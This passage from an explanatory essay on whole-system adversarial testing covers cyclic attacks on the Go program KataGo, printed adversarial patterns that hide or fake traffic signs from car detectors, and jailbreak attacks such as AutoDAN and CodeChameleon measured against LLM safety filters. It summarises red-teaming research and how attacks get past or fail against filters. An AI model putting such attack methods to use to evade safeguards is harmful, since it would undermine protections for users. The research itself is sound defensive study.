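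The complaint was stronger against the results for KataGo with search. A participant in the online discussion said Wu had reproduced the network's weakness but found that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. The researchers later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of actual matches. Without search, the adversary still won 1,047 of 1,048 games. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won 15.3% of games, and at 32 or more visits it could not exploit KataGo at all. The headline claim of beating a near-superhuman opponent more than half the time did not hold for this attack. The two tests with search gave very different results because their other settings differed.

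The 15.3% win rate understates what the attack could achieve. The adversary's search assumed that KataGo would play straight from its policy, when KataGo was in fact searching too. When the researchers had the adversary simulate KataGo's search exactly, it won 87.8% of games at 8 visits. According to the project's page *Pass attack*, this was about the most search the attack could overcome, and its win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits. If an attack succeeds less often after a tester restores a part, the part may therefore be protecting the system, or the attack may only have failed to account for it.

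### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the attack against KataGo with the restriction on passing in place, so the adversary had to find another way to win. This time they trained the adversary against a series of gradually stronger targets, ending with versions that used 131,072 visits per move. By January 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported a win rate above 77% against KataGo with search, and further training raised it.

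The new adversary builds a small group that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could save its stones with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late to save them, and then loses the whole group and the game.

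The project's page *Cyclic attack* gives this adversary's results, which appear below with those for the passing adversary. All the games involve the same KataGo network.

| Attack | How KataGo played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | No search | 99.9% |
| Passing | 8 visits; adversary assumed no search | 15.3% |
| Passing | 8 visits; adversary simulated the search exactly | 87.8% |
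| Passing | 16 visits; adversary simulated the search exactly | 8% |
| Cyclic | No search, passing restricted | 100% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 visits, passing restricted | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | 10 million visits | 72% |

Both attacks win almost every game against a program that doesn't search, so a tester who saw only those results could not have told them apart. Searching a couple of dozen positions before each move is enough to stop one attack, but the other still wins most of its games against a program that searches ten million.

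The results with search also show that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. KataGo's network already had the cyclic weakness when the corrected tests of the passing attack might have led someone to conclude that 32 visits made it safe.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the cyclic adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, compared with 0.13% for the passing adversary. Most of the difference comes from the search, because a training game takes more computation when the opponent examines thousands of positions per move.

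Attackers don't need to repeat that work, though. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned the method, and beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, by hand while each used 100,000 visits. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a popular Go server, and won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other programs have the same weakness as KataGo. The trained adversary, unchanged, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

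The restriction on passing, added as a safeguard, also introduced a weakness. In some positions, called *seki*, whichever side moves first in a shared area loses its stones there, so neither side should play there. With the restriction, KataGo can run out of other moves and have to do so. One trained adversary won by setting up such positions, but it lost to KataGo without the restriction. The restriction only removes options, namely early passes and moves inside KataGo's own secure territory, but the move KataGo plays instead may be worse.

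### Why search corrects one error and repeats the other

Search can correct the passing error because two consecutive passes end the game, and the program then scores the board by the rules, which gives it information the network lacks. On a scale from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the network might rate the position after KataGo's pass at 0.99. When a visit tries a pass by the opponent in reply, the program counts the board and records a loss, or 0. The average for passing drops from 0.99 to about 0.50. The search favors the opponent's replies that are worst for KataGo, so later visits tend to return to the double pass, and the average falls to 0.33 and then 0.25. Other moves still average about 0.99, so KataGo plays one of those.

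The number of visits this takes depends mainly on how soon the search tries the opponent's pass, which depends on the probability the policy gives it. The search often hasn't tried the pass after 8 visits but usually has after 16, which fits the fall from 87.8% to 8%.

In the cyclic attack, the search relies on the network to evaluate the final position of every line it examines, until a line reaches the capture. Suppose the capture is eight moves away and the search has added 1,000 positions, none of them that deep. The network rates the doomed group as safe in each one, so the ratings are all near 0.99 and so is their average. Averaging removes random errors, but not an error that is the same every time.

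After the capture, the network can easily identify who is ahead, but the search has to reach that position first. If each side had just three plausible moves at every turn, there would be 6,561 lines of eight moves and 531,441 lines of twelve. KataGo's way of choosing which lines to examine makes the problem worse here. It spends visits on moves with high values and probabilities, so a move that rescues a group rated as safe gets few visits.

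Wu has suggested that the network misjudges such groups because it counts the same liberties repeatedly. Information about liberties passes from stone to stone through the network's layers, and in a loop it may travel all the way round and be counted again, so that the network rates the group as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this explanation in detail, but the researchers showed that the loop matters. They took positions with a closed loop and broke the loop by changing one or two stones, in ways that had almost no effect on the score, the safety of any group or the best next move. Many versions of the network evaluated the original and changed positions very differently. The researchers ran this experiment without any search, and it explains the full program's failure better than more lost games would.

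The adversary's training history fits the same account. About 40% of the way through training, it was winning when KataGo played without search, by capturing large groups that had few liberties left. KataGo could usually have saved the group until the move before the capture, so a search could detect the threat in time. That version of the adversary won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary consistently beat strong search only towards the end of training, when KataGo's decisive mistake came several moves before the capture.

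### How much search would be enough

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, because it could follow every line of play to the end of the game. Wang and colleagues tried to find out how much a realistic amount of search helps. Win rates alone aren't enough to tell, because an adversary that assumes KataGo doesn't search will win less often as KataGo searches more, even if KataGo's judgement hasn't improved. A program that searches more might also build fewer loops for unrelated reasons.

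The researchers then tested the effect of more search on fixed positions. They took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move to a version of the adversary trained only against opponents using at most 256. In each game, the team's Go expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. More search improved KataGo's play in these positions. It chose a winning move in five of the ten with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

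The fully trained adversary, however, sets traps that require looking further ahead to avoid. Against opponents with more search, the decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

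The 72% at ten million visits probably understates the problem. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine. In five of those nine, it reached a winning position and then made a mistake because it again modeled KataGo as playing without search. When the researchers had it simulate some of KataGo's search in those positions, it found the right move every time. One position required simulating 100,000 visits, as 10,000 weren't enough, but ten were enough in two others.

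Search also gave only partial protection to a reproduction of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. According to Wang and colleagues, an adversary built by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues won 90% of games against it when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits, so the proven exploitability fell from 0.40 to 0.15. The 800-visit result is hard to judge because this version of AlphaZero is not public and never played KataGo or a human. Estimates of its strength with 800 visits range from a top-300 human to slightly superhuman.

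### Attacks on defended versions

In December 2022 Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first about 0.08%, from positions with such loops. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 5.9% of its games against the newest network without search, and none when KataGo used search. Testing only against the original adversary would have suggested that the problem was solved. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

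Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Without using a loop, one of their adversaries won 91% of games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, playing at 512 visits, where it is well above human level. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then has to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

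The gift attack works less often as KataGo searches more. Presumably the mistake's consequences appear within a few moves, as with passing, so more search catches them, though Tseng and colleagues don't trace the mechanism. Cyclic attacks again held up better against search. Wu added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another cyclic adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

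Some cyclic attacks, however, weaken with more search. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained an adversary against KataGo and then KataGo against that adversary. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits. This adversary also used a loop, but it became less effective as KataGo searched more. The type of error alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will survive more search, and a tester still has to run the attack at the amount of search that people will use.

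The nine rounds also provide some evidence for the argument that a network doesn't need to learn to avoid mistakes that search will catch. With 16 or more visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary from the previous round. It still lost to that adversary when it used almost no search, despite having just trained against it. The training apparently produced a network that was good enough with a little search, and its remaining weaknesses without search don't matter to anyone who always uses some.

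The last adversary in the series won 42% of its games against the final version at 65,536 visits. This is below half, so it does not meet the definition of exploitability. But an opponent that plays poor Go should win practically no games against a superhuman program, so 42% is a serious failure. Tseng and colleagues therefore also consider whether an opponent can make the program commit losing blunders that a human would not, and whether the program can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by computing more during play.

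The researchers also tested whether the type of network caused the vulnerability. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant points directly, but cyclic attacks beat it as well. This makes self-play the most likely cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may have little reason to explore the positions these attacks create. If so, replacing the network with another trained by self-play would not protect the program, and neither would a search that relies on that network's evaluations.

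## Removing the rest of the car: attacks on traffic-sign recognition

KataGo's search could not correct an error that the network repeated in every position it examined. In a car, the tracker that processes the detector's output has a similar limit. It can make up for a few missed frames, but not for a detector that keeps missing a stop sign until the car is too close to stop in time. A tester who only counts missed frames can therefore give a high score to an attack that never makes a car do anything wrong.

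### From a camera frame to the brakes

The tracker opens a record for an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and deletes the record only after several consecutive misses. Baidu Apollo, an industrial self-driving program, opens a record after four detections and deletes it after six misses. Autoware, an open-source program, requires three detections and five misses, while one research tracker deletes a record only after 40 misses.

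When the records include a stop sign ahead, the planner has to start braking early enough to stop at it. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), that is 15 metres if the car brakes hard (6 m/s²) and 26 metres if it brakes gently (3.4 m/s²).

To make the car run the sign, an attack usually has to leave the tracker with no record of the sign when the car reaches its braking distance. Misses much farther away don't matter if the detector couldn't have recognised the sign from there, and misses closer in usually come too late because the car is already braking. One of the four conditions for a valid inference is that the fault passes through the other parts of the system. Whether it does depends on speeds and distances that a test of the detector alone leaves out.

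### How few tests covered the whole car

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacking and defending driving AI. Researchers had tested only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences (25.4%) on a whole driving system. For camera object detection, the part they had studied most, the figure was 7.4%. Such tests were normal in neighbouring fields, where earlier surveys had found them in all the attack papers on drones and in 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition. One likely reason they are rarer in driving research is cost, since a self-driving research vehicle can cost $250,000.

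The survey also cites an estimate that an attack can fool a camera detector in up to 98% of frames and still not affect the tracker. If misses are independent, the probability of 40 in a row is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so a tracker that drops a sign only after 40 consecutive misses will often keep it.

Shen and colleagues then tried three stop-sign attacks on a simulated car, in 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. Two never caused the car to cross the stop line. The third, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it made the car cross the line only at 10 mph, the lowest speed tested. The tracker had already recorded the sign from farther away, and at higher speeds the car did not spend enough frames close to the sign for the tracker to delete the record.

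### The 2023 simulation study

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied the gap in more detail. They chose the most effective published attacks on four detectors: versions 2, 3 and 5 of the fast YOLO detector, and the slower Faster R-CNN. The three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, all use printed patterns on the face of the sign. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt two and used sign images supplied by the inventors of the third.

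The researchers printed full-size signs and filmed them along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed, from random starting positions. In each frame, the simulation randomly kept or dropped the detection, with the chance of keeping it set to the detection rate measured at that distance. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and conventional controllers.

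Averaged over the nine bands, RP2 hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 71.2% of frames. SIB and FTE each hid it from YOLO v3 in about 53%, FTE hid it from YOLO v5 in 41%, and SIB hid it from Faster R-CNN in 5.2%. None of these attacks caused a violation at any speed where the car stopped properly for an unaltered sign.

At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign attacked with SIB in 90.4% of frames, compared with 100% for an unaltered sign. With misses in 9.6% of frames, the probability of six misses in a row is 0.096⁶, which is less than one in a million. The tracker therefore had the sign on record in time, even though the detector had missed it in most frames from farther away.

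The 71.2% for RP2 is even less informative than the lack of violations suggests. YOLO v2 cannot detect an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres, but five of the nine distance bands lie beyond that point, and the average counts nearly every frame in them as a success for the attack. An unaltered sign is "hidden" 66.4% of the time by the same measure. Between 5 and 20 metres, where hiding the sign could have made a difference, the pattern raised the miss rate only from 32.5% to 33.1%.

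### Redesigning the attack around the braking distance

The same researchers then changed how an attacker designs the pattern. Earlier methods optimised it for a wide range of sign sizes in the image and gave every size equal weight. But a sign's size in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, so as a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small in many frames and large in only a few. The new method weights the sizes accordingly. It also excludes distances at which the car can no longer stop or the sign is still too far away to detect.

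Wang and colleagues applied both changes to three of the attacks. The critical distances in the table run from 5 metres to roughly the limit of each detector's range.

| Attack and detector | Version | Misses, all distances | Misses, critical distances | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| RP2, YOLO v2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
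| FTE, YOLO v3 | Original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | Original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

On average, violations rose by about 70 percentage points. The detectors had a dangerous flaw, but the earlier tests measured the wrong thing, so their scores could not show which attacks would exploit it. On YOLO v3, the original RP2 attack and the redesigned FTE attack have almost the same overall score (71.2% and 70.4%), but the first caused no violations and the second caused them in most runs.

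The redesigned attacks worked better at higher speeds, whereas ShapeShifter worked better at lower ones. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks small and is easier to hide. At 25 mph the car can wait to brake until it is about 10 metres away, and the redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. Even the 10% violation rate in the table required a further adjustment to the pattern. ShapeShifter was strong only at close range, so it depended on the car moving slowly.

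### How far the simulation can be trusted

The original attacks failed partly because the simulated car braked hard. When the researchers varied the settings for YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the original FTE attack still caused no violations under hard braking. With gentle braking, which requires about 36 metres, violations occurred in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Some of these violations might have happened without the attack, because YOLO v5 detects even an unaltered sign in only about half the frames at 30 to 35 metres.

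The stop-sign result also doesn't extend to other objects, so it doesn't show that attacks on detectors are harmless in general. In a similar test with a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector, the original pattern led to collisions in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and the redesigned one in about 82%.

Dropping detections at random treats each frame as independent of the one before. Real misses probably come in clusters, since consecutive frames show nearly the same view, and clusters of misses cause a tracker to delete a record. The simulation may therefore have made the original attacks look weaker than they are. Each setting was also run only ten times, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

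The study also favoured the attacker by giving the attacks full knowledge of the detector and by having the car rely on its camera, with no laser scanner to cross-check what the camera missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real vehicles remained unclear. Some evidence suggests that simulated detections resemble real ones. Over 20 real drives past a ShapeShifter sign, Shen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 between the detection results on the road and in their simulator. This is stronger evidence that the simulated camera images are realistic than that the simulated car is.

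### Tests on commercial cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, used classifiers they had trained themselves to alter speed-limit signs, then drove a production car past printed copies. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. But the researchers had started with about 1,500 candidates, tested them on a television screen using a camera and a different classifier, and printed only some of the best. The 40% is therefore a success rate for selected signs, which is relevant to an attacker who can select signs the same way. The researchers also counted it as a success when the sign reader froze for about a minute.

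In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They built one version of each of three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) against YOLO v5 and another against Faster R-CNN, then tried them on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both. That gave 30 combinations of attack, source detector, car and sign, and they drove past each sign three times.

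In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. The other two worked in all three trials, both against the stop-sign function of the car that could read both kinds of sign. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to other models. Those reported transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. FTE failed on every car despite having the highest rate, 89.8%, while one version of RP2, which had the lowest at 18.9%, worked in all three trials on one car.

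The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright sun, and judged success by whether the right sign appeared on the car's display. The "system" they tested was therefore the sign-recognition feature, and they did not test whether a car would brake. They tried each combination only three times, so an attack that never worked could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, though 84 failures in a row across the 28 combinations make a generally high rate very unlikely. They also had no access to the cars' own software, so the results show how well these published patterns carry over to these cars. An attacker who could study one car's detector might do much better.

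### Hiding needs every moment, faking needs one

While looking for an explanation, the researchers found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position, which can be much longer than an ordinary tracker would keep it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there.

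Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into moments, each just long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed at every moment, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. To fake a sign, it need succeed only once. If fᵢ is the attack's chance of success at moment i, and the moments are independent, then

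chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

The table shows how quickly the two diverge from the rate at a single moment.

| Number of moments | Hiding, 90% success at each moment | Faking, 10% success at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

Over ten moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds on 35% of approaches, while one with a 10% chance of faking a sign at each moment succeeds on 65%.

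An attack's average success rate over the whole approach doesn't show this difference. Suppose an attack always fails in the far half of the approach and always succeeds in the near half, so its average is 50%. It would never work for hiding a sign, because the car would have already stored the sign in the far half, but it would always work for faking one.

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to recalculate results for the attacks, this time against the detectors they were designed for. RP2's average of 56.8% became a 6.6% chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach. FTE's figure fell from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. RP2's 56.8% comes from the same distance-band figures that gave 71.2% in the simulation study, but it is lower because it leaves out the bands beyond 30 metres.

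The recalculation can also reverse a comparison between attacks. SIB has one version that hides signs and one that fakes them. The hiding version was about three times as successful frame by frame, but with the car's memory taken into account, it succeeded 45.1% of the time and the faking version 87.6%. A technique proposed with SIB was meant to make fake signs work over a wider range of distances. Adding it to RP2 raised the frame-by-frame success rate by about 22 percentage points, but raised the chance of fooling a car with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

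These calculations assume that the outcomes at different moments are independent, which is doubtful. If success depends mainly on something that lasts for the whole approach, such as the light or how a particular detector responds to a particular print, the outcomes at ten moments may be nearly all the same. In the extreme case, where the outcome is the same at every moment, a 90% success rate at each moment means hiding the sign on 90% of approaches. In the tests on commercial cars, every combination worked either three times or not at all, which could mean that the outcomes at different moments were closely linked, or that the chances of success were close to 0 or 1.

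Memory also can't fully explain why most attacks on the commercial cars failed. All six attacks on the stop-sign function failed on the car without the long memory, and the car on which two attacks worked had the memory. The patterns may not have worked on most of the cars' detectors.

If memory played a part, the low test speed made the sign harder to hide than it would be at normal road speeds. A sign visible from 30 metres stays in view for about 13 seconds at 5 mph but a little over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If the attack had to hide the sign once every second, with an independent 90% chance of success each time, it would hide the sign throughout 24% of slow approaches and 79% of fast ones.

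### Whole-vehicle tests since 2025

A fake sign has to work only once, but early enough for the car to react. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that a car recognises as traffic signs but most people do not. Two commercial cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. In a simulation of the whole vehicle, the new posters made the car stop in all ten runs, while earlier attacks, including SIB, never did because their patterns were detected only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. In a separate comparison on YOLO v3, the detector SIB was built for, SIB's fake sign worked from only about 15 metres away, and the new one from 30.

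Other parts of a car can override the network's output even when the attack changes that output at the right time. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used printed patches to attack three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three. On two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, the team also tried patches meant to steer the car off course. These changed the path that the network proposed, but the car stayed in its lane. Both programs compare the proposed path with the next point on the route, which they locate by GPS, and steer towards that point if the two differ too much.

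The researchers switched these rules off to find out which part was protecting the car. The steering attack then succeeded against TCP but still failed against NEAT, probably because NEAT's controller, which turns the proposed path into steering commands, smoothed out the error. When they replaced the network's proposed direction with a constant turn, NEAT left its lane only with the rules off. So NEAT's rules can stop a large error, but its controller was apparently enough to absorb the smaller one the patch produced. Switching off the GPS rules only in TCP would have suggested that nothing else protected the car.

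Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. In the other locations, an attacker who knew the rules might look for a deviation too small to trigger them. The attacker in this study knew only the network, so the patches were not designed to do this. The rules correct only the steering, which may be why they gave no protection against the patches that stopped the car.

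*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that safety features can interfere with one another and stresses that automatic emergency braking needs its own sensors. If the brakes rely on the same camera as the rest of the system, one patch may defeat both.

Researchers don't always know why an attack that fools the detector fails to change what the car does. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patterns that a detector misclassified as stop signs. In several tests, the detector reported many false signs but the car didn't stop. The paper leaves the cause to future work. Without knowing the cause, nobody can say whether a small change to the pattern would make the car stop.

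Some newer studies account for the 2023 finding in their methods. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites it as a central reason for testing on physical hardware, where the car's movements affect what its camera sees. *AdROD* (2026) tests a proposed defence against one of the redesigned patterns, attached to a real stop sign on a private road, and also tests the defence in a full loop from camera to controls.

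*ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that reason about the scene before acting, changes the measure of success. It counts an attack as successful only if the car's deviation averages above a threshold over an unbroken stretch of the drive. An average over the whole drive can understate an attack whose effects build up late, and a single bad moment may be noise. The study also subtracts any deviation that occurs without an attack. The same subtraction would have cut RP2's 71.2% against YOLO v2 to about 5 percentage points.

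## Removing the filters around a language model

Most published jailbreak tests leave out a chatbot's filters, much as the early stop-sign tests left out the car's tracker. A plain filter can only block, so leaving it out may overstate how often a fixed set of prompts gets past the full system, but cannot understate it. How much it overstates this depends on the filter and on whether the attacker has planned for the filter.

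### What filters do, and why tests omit them

An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. If either filter blocks the text, the user gets a stock refusal. Some filters look for fixed patterns or for improbable strings of text. According to *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the check for improbable text catches little besides attacks that add gibberish to a request. Other filters are themselves language models, trained or instructed to recognise harmful text. Many filters return a score, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests.

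Xin and colleagues observe that earlier evaluations, including the standard benchmarks, concentrated on the model and mostly ignored filters. Researchers studying how well refusal training works have a good reason to leave filters out, because a filter would hide what they are trying to measure. Including filters also raises practical problems. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) say they avoided the strongest commercial models partly because the attacks almost never worked in pilot runs, which left little to compare. A provider may also tighten the filters on an account it has flagged, so repeating a test can give different results.

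### Ten attacks and six filters

To find out how much the filters matter, Xin and colleagues merged five existing collections of harmful prompts and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 prompts in ten categories. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is paired with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed in recent decades.

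They ran ten published attacks, though not every attack on every model. The targets were five small open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They tested six filters, one at a time:

- OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier for several kinds of harmful content
- LlamaGuard, a Meta language model fine-tuned to classify prompts and replies
- PromptGuard, a small Meta classifier for jailbreaks and injected instructions
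- InjecGuard, a similar classifier trained to raise fewer false alarms
- GradSafe, which examines a language model's gradients and can check only prompts
- o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that they simply asked whether a text was harmful

For each combination, they report the attack success rate on the bare model, as judged by GPT-4; the share of prompts the filter flags; the share of replies it flags; and the *pass rate*, the share of cases in which it flags neither the prompt nor the reply. The table gives the bare model's attack success rate, then the pass rate for each filter.

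| Attack and model | Success on bare model | OpenAI | LlamaGuard | PromptGuard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, Mistral-7B | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral-7B | 98% | 37% | 13% | 0% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DrAttack, Mistral-7B | 67% | 29% | 26% | 0% | 38% | 91% | 2% |
| ReNeLLM, Vicuna-7B | 85% | 35% | 5% | 1% | 8% | 99% | 0% |
| CodeChameleon, GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 47% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
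| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 27% | 12% | 0% | 18% | 85% | 1% |

Checking a model's replies as well as the prompts can catch many more attacks. With CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task, OpenAI's service flagged only 1% of the prompts to GPT-4 Turbo but 53% of the replies. With AutoDAN on Mistral-7B, o3 flagged 23% of the prompts and 86% of the replies.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, so earlier tests may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice. The Adaptive attack, in the top row, strongly supports this conclusion. Despite its name, it adapts only to the model and ignores the filters. It almost always succeeded against the model without filters, but five of the six filters stopped it completely.

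### What the pass rate leaves open

The pass rate includes prompts that the model refused, so it is not the success rate against the full system. DeepInception never got a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-7B, yet 27% of its attempts passed OpenAI's filter. The filter did not need to stop those attempts, because they failed anyway.

An attack on the full system has to beat both the model and the filter with the same prompt. If s is the success rate on the bare model and p is the filter's pass rate, the success rate against the full system is at least s + p − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of s and p. For AutoDAN on Mistral-7B with OpenAI's filter, this gives a range of 35% to 37%, down from 98% without the filter. For CodeChameleon on GPT-4 Turbo, the range is 1% to 47%, so the filter may have stopped nearly all the successful attacks or hardly any of them.

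The same problem weakens one of the paper's smaller conclusions. Pass rates tended to be higher for the two Llama models, and Xin and colleagues infer that the attacks that succeed against these models are stealthier. But the Llama models also refused more often, and an output filter should let refusals through. LlamaGuard flagged 81% of Mistral-7B's replies to AutoDAN and only 28% of Llama 2's. AutoDAN succeeded against Mistral-7B 98% of the time and against Llama 2 17% of the time, so one would expect a gap like this even if successful attacks on the two models were equally easy to detect.

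Wang, Ji and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting both the success rate of attacks against the full system and the share of attacks that each filter let through. In one of their tests, an unprotected Llama 3 model gave harmful replies to 14 of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali (4.4%). An input filter called WildGuard blocked a fifth of the prompts, but the success rate stayed at 4.4%. GuardReasoner, which reasons about a prompt before classifying it, blocked 65%. Multiplying its 35% miss rate by the model's 4.4% failure rate predicts a success rate of 1.5%, but the measured rate was 2.9%, or nine prompts. The counts are small, but they suggest that these filters mostly blocked prompts the model would have refused anyway.

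### Strict filters also block harmless requests

PromptGuard has the lowest pass rate, or ties for it, in every row of the table except one, but it also flagged all 417 harmless prompts. A filter that blocked all text would have done as well, so these results are no evidence that filters can distinguish attacks from ordinary requests.

The other filters wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts than o3. On prompts with no jailbreak, o3 caught 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. LlamaGuard caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6%, while OpenAI's service caught 77% and wrongly flagged 5%. Since the harmless prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, false alarms would be rarer in ordinary traffic. They would mostly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about sensitive subjects, such as historians. Using o3 also added about seven seconds and one US cent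 per exchange.

The claim that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack is thus weaker than it sounds. It relies on choosing the best filter for each attack after seeing the results, whereas a developer has to choose in advance and accept the false alarms. With LlamaGuard, a plausible choice, AutoDAN's success rate against Mistral-7B would have been between 11% and 13%. That is still far below 98%, so the main conclusion holds for this attack, although some attempts would still succeed.

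A developer can also combine several defences. Luo and Han tested 15, including filters and methods that rewrite the prompt, and looked for combinations that leave the chatbot useful. Their strongest recommended combination cut attack success rates by an average of 97.4% across five attacks on two older models. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini, it cut them by 100% but also refused 7.6% of 250 harmless prompts that sound sensitive. The model refused none of those prompts without the defences. The lightest combination refused 1.2% of those prompts and cut attack success rates by 90.4%.

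These cuts are relative to each attack's success rate on the unprotected model. If an attack originally worked on 90% of requests, a 90% cut still leaves it working on 9%.

### Attacks that take account of the filters

The inventors of the attacks in these studies mostly developed them against models alone, so they had no reason to keep a version that was slightly worse at fooling the model but much better at getting past a filter. Luo and Han reinforced this bias when they narrowed 19 attacks to five by keeping those that did best against undefended models. They acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences, but argue that choosing attacks to suit each defence would look like cherry-picking and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources.

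That is a reasonable way to compare defences under equal conditions, but it estimates the worst case poorly, because the attack that works best against the full system may have ranked tenth against the bare model.

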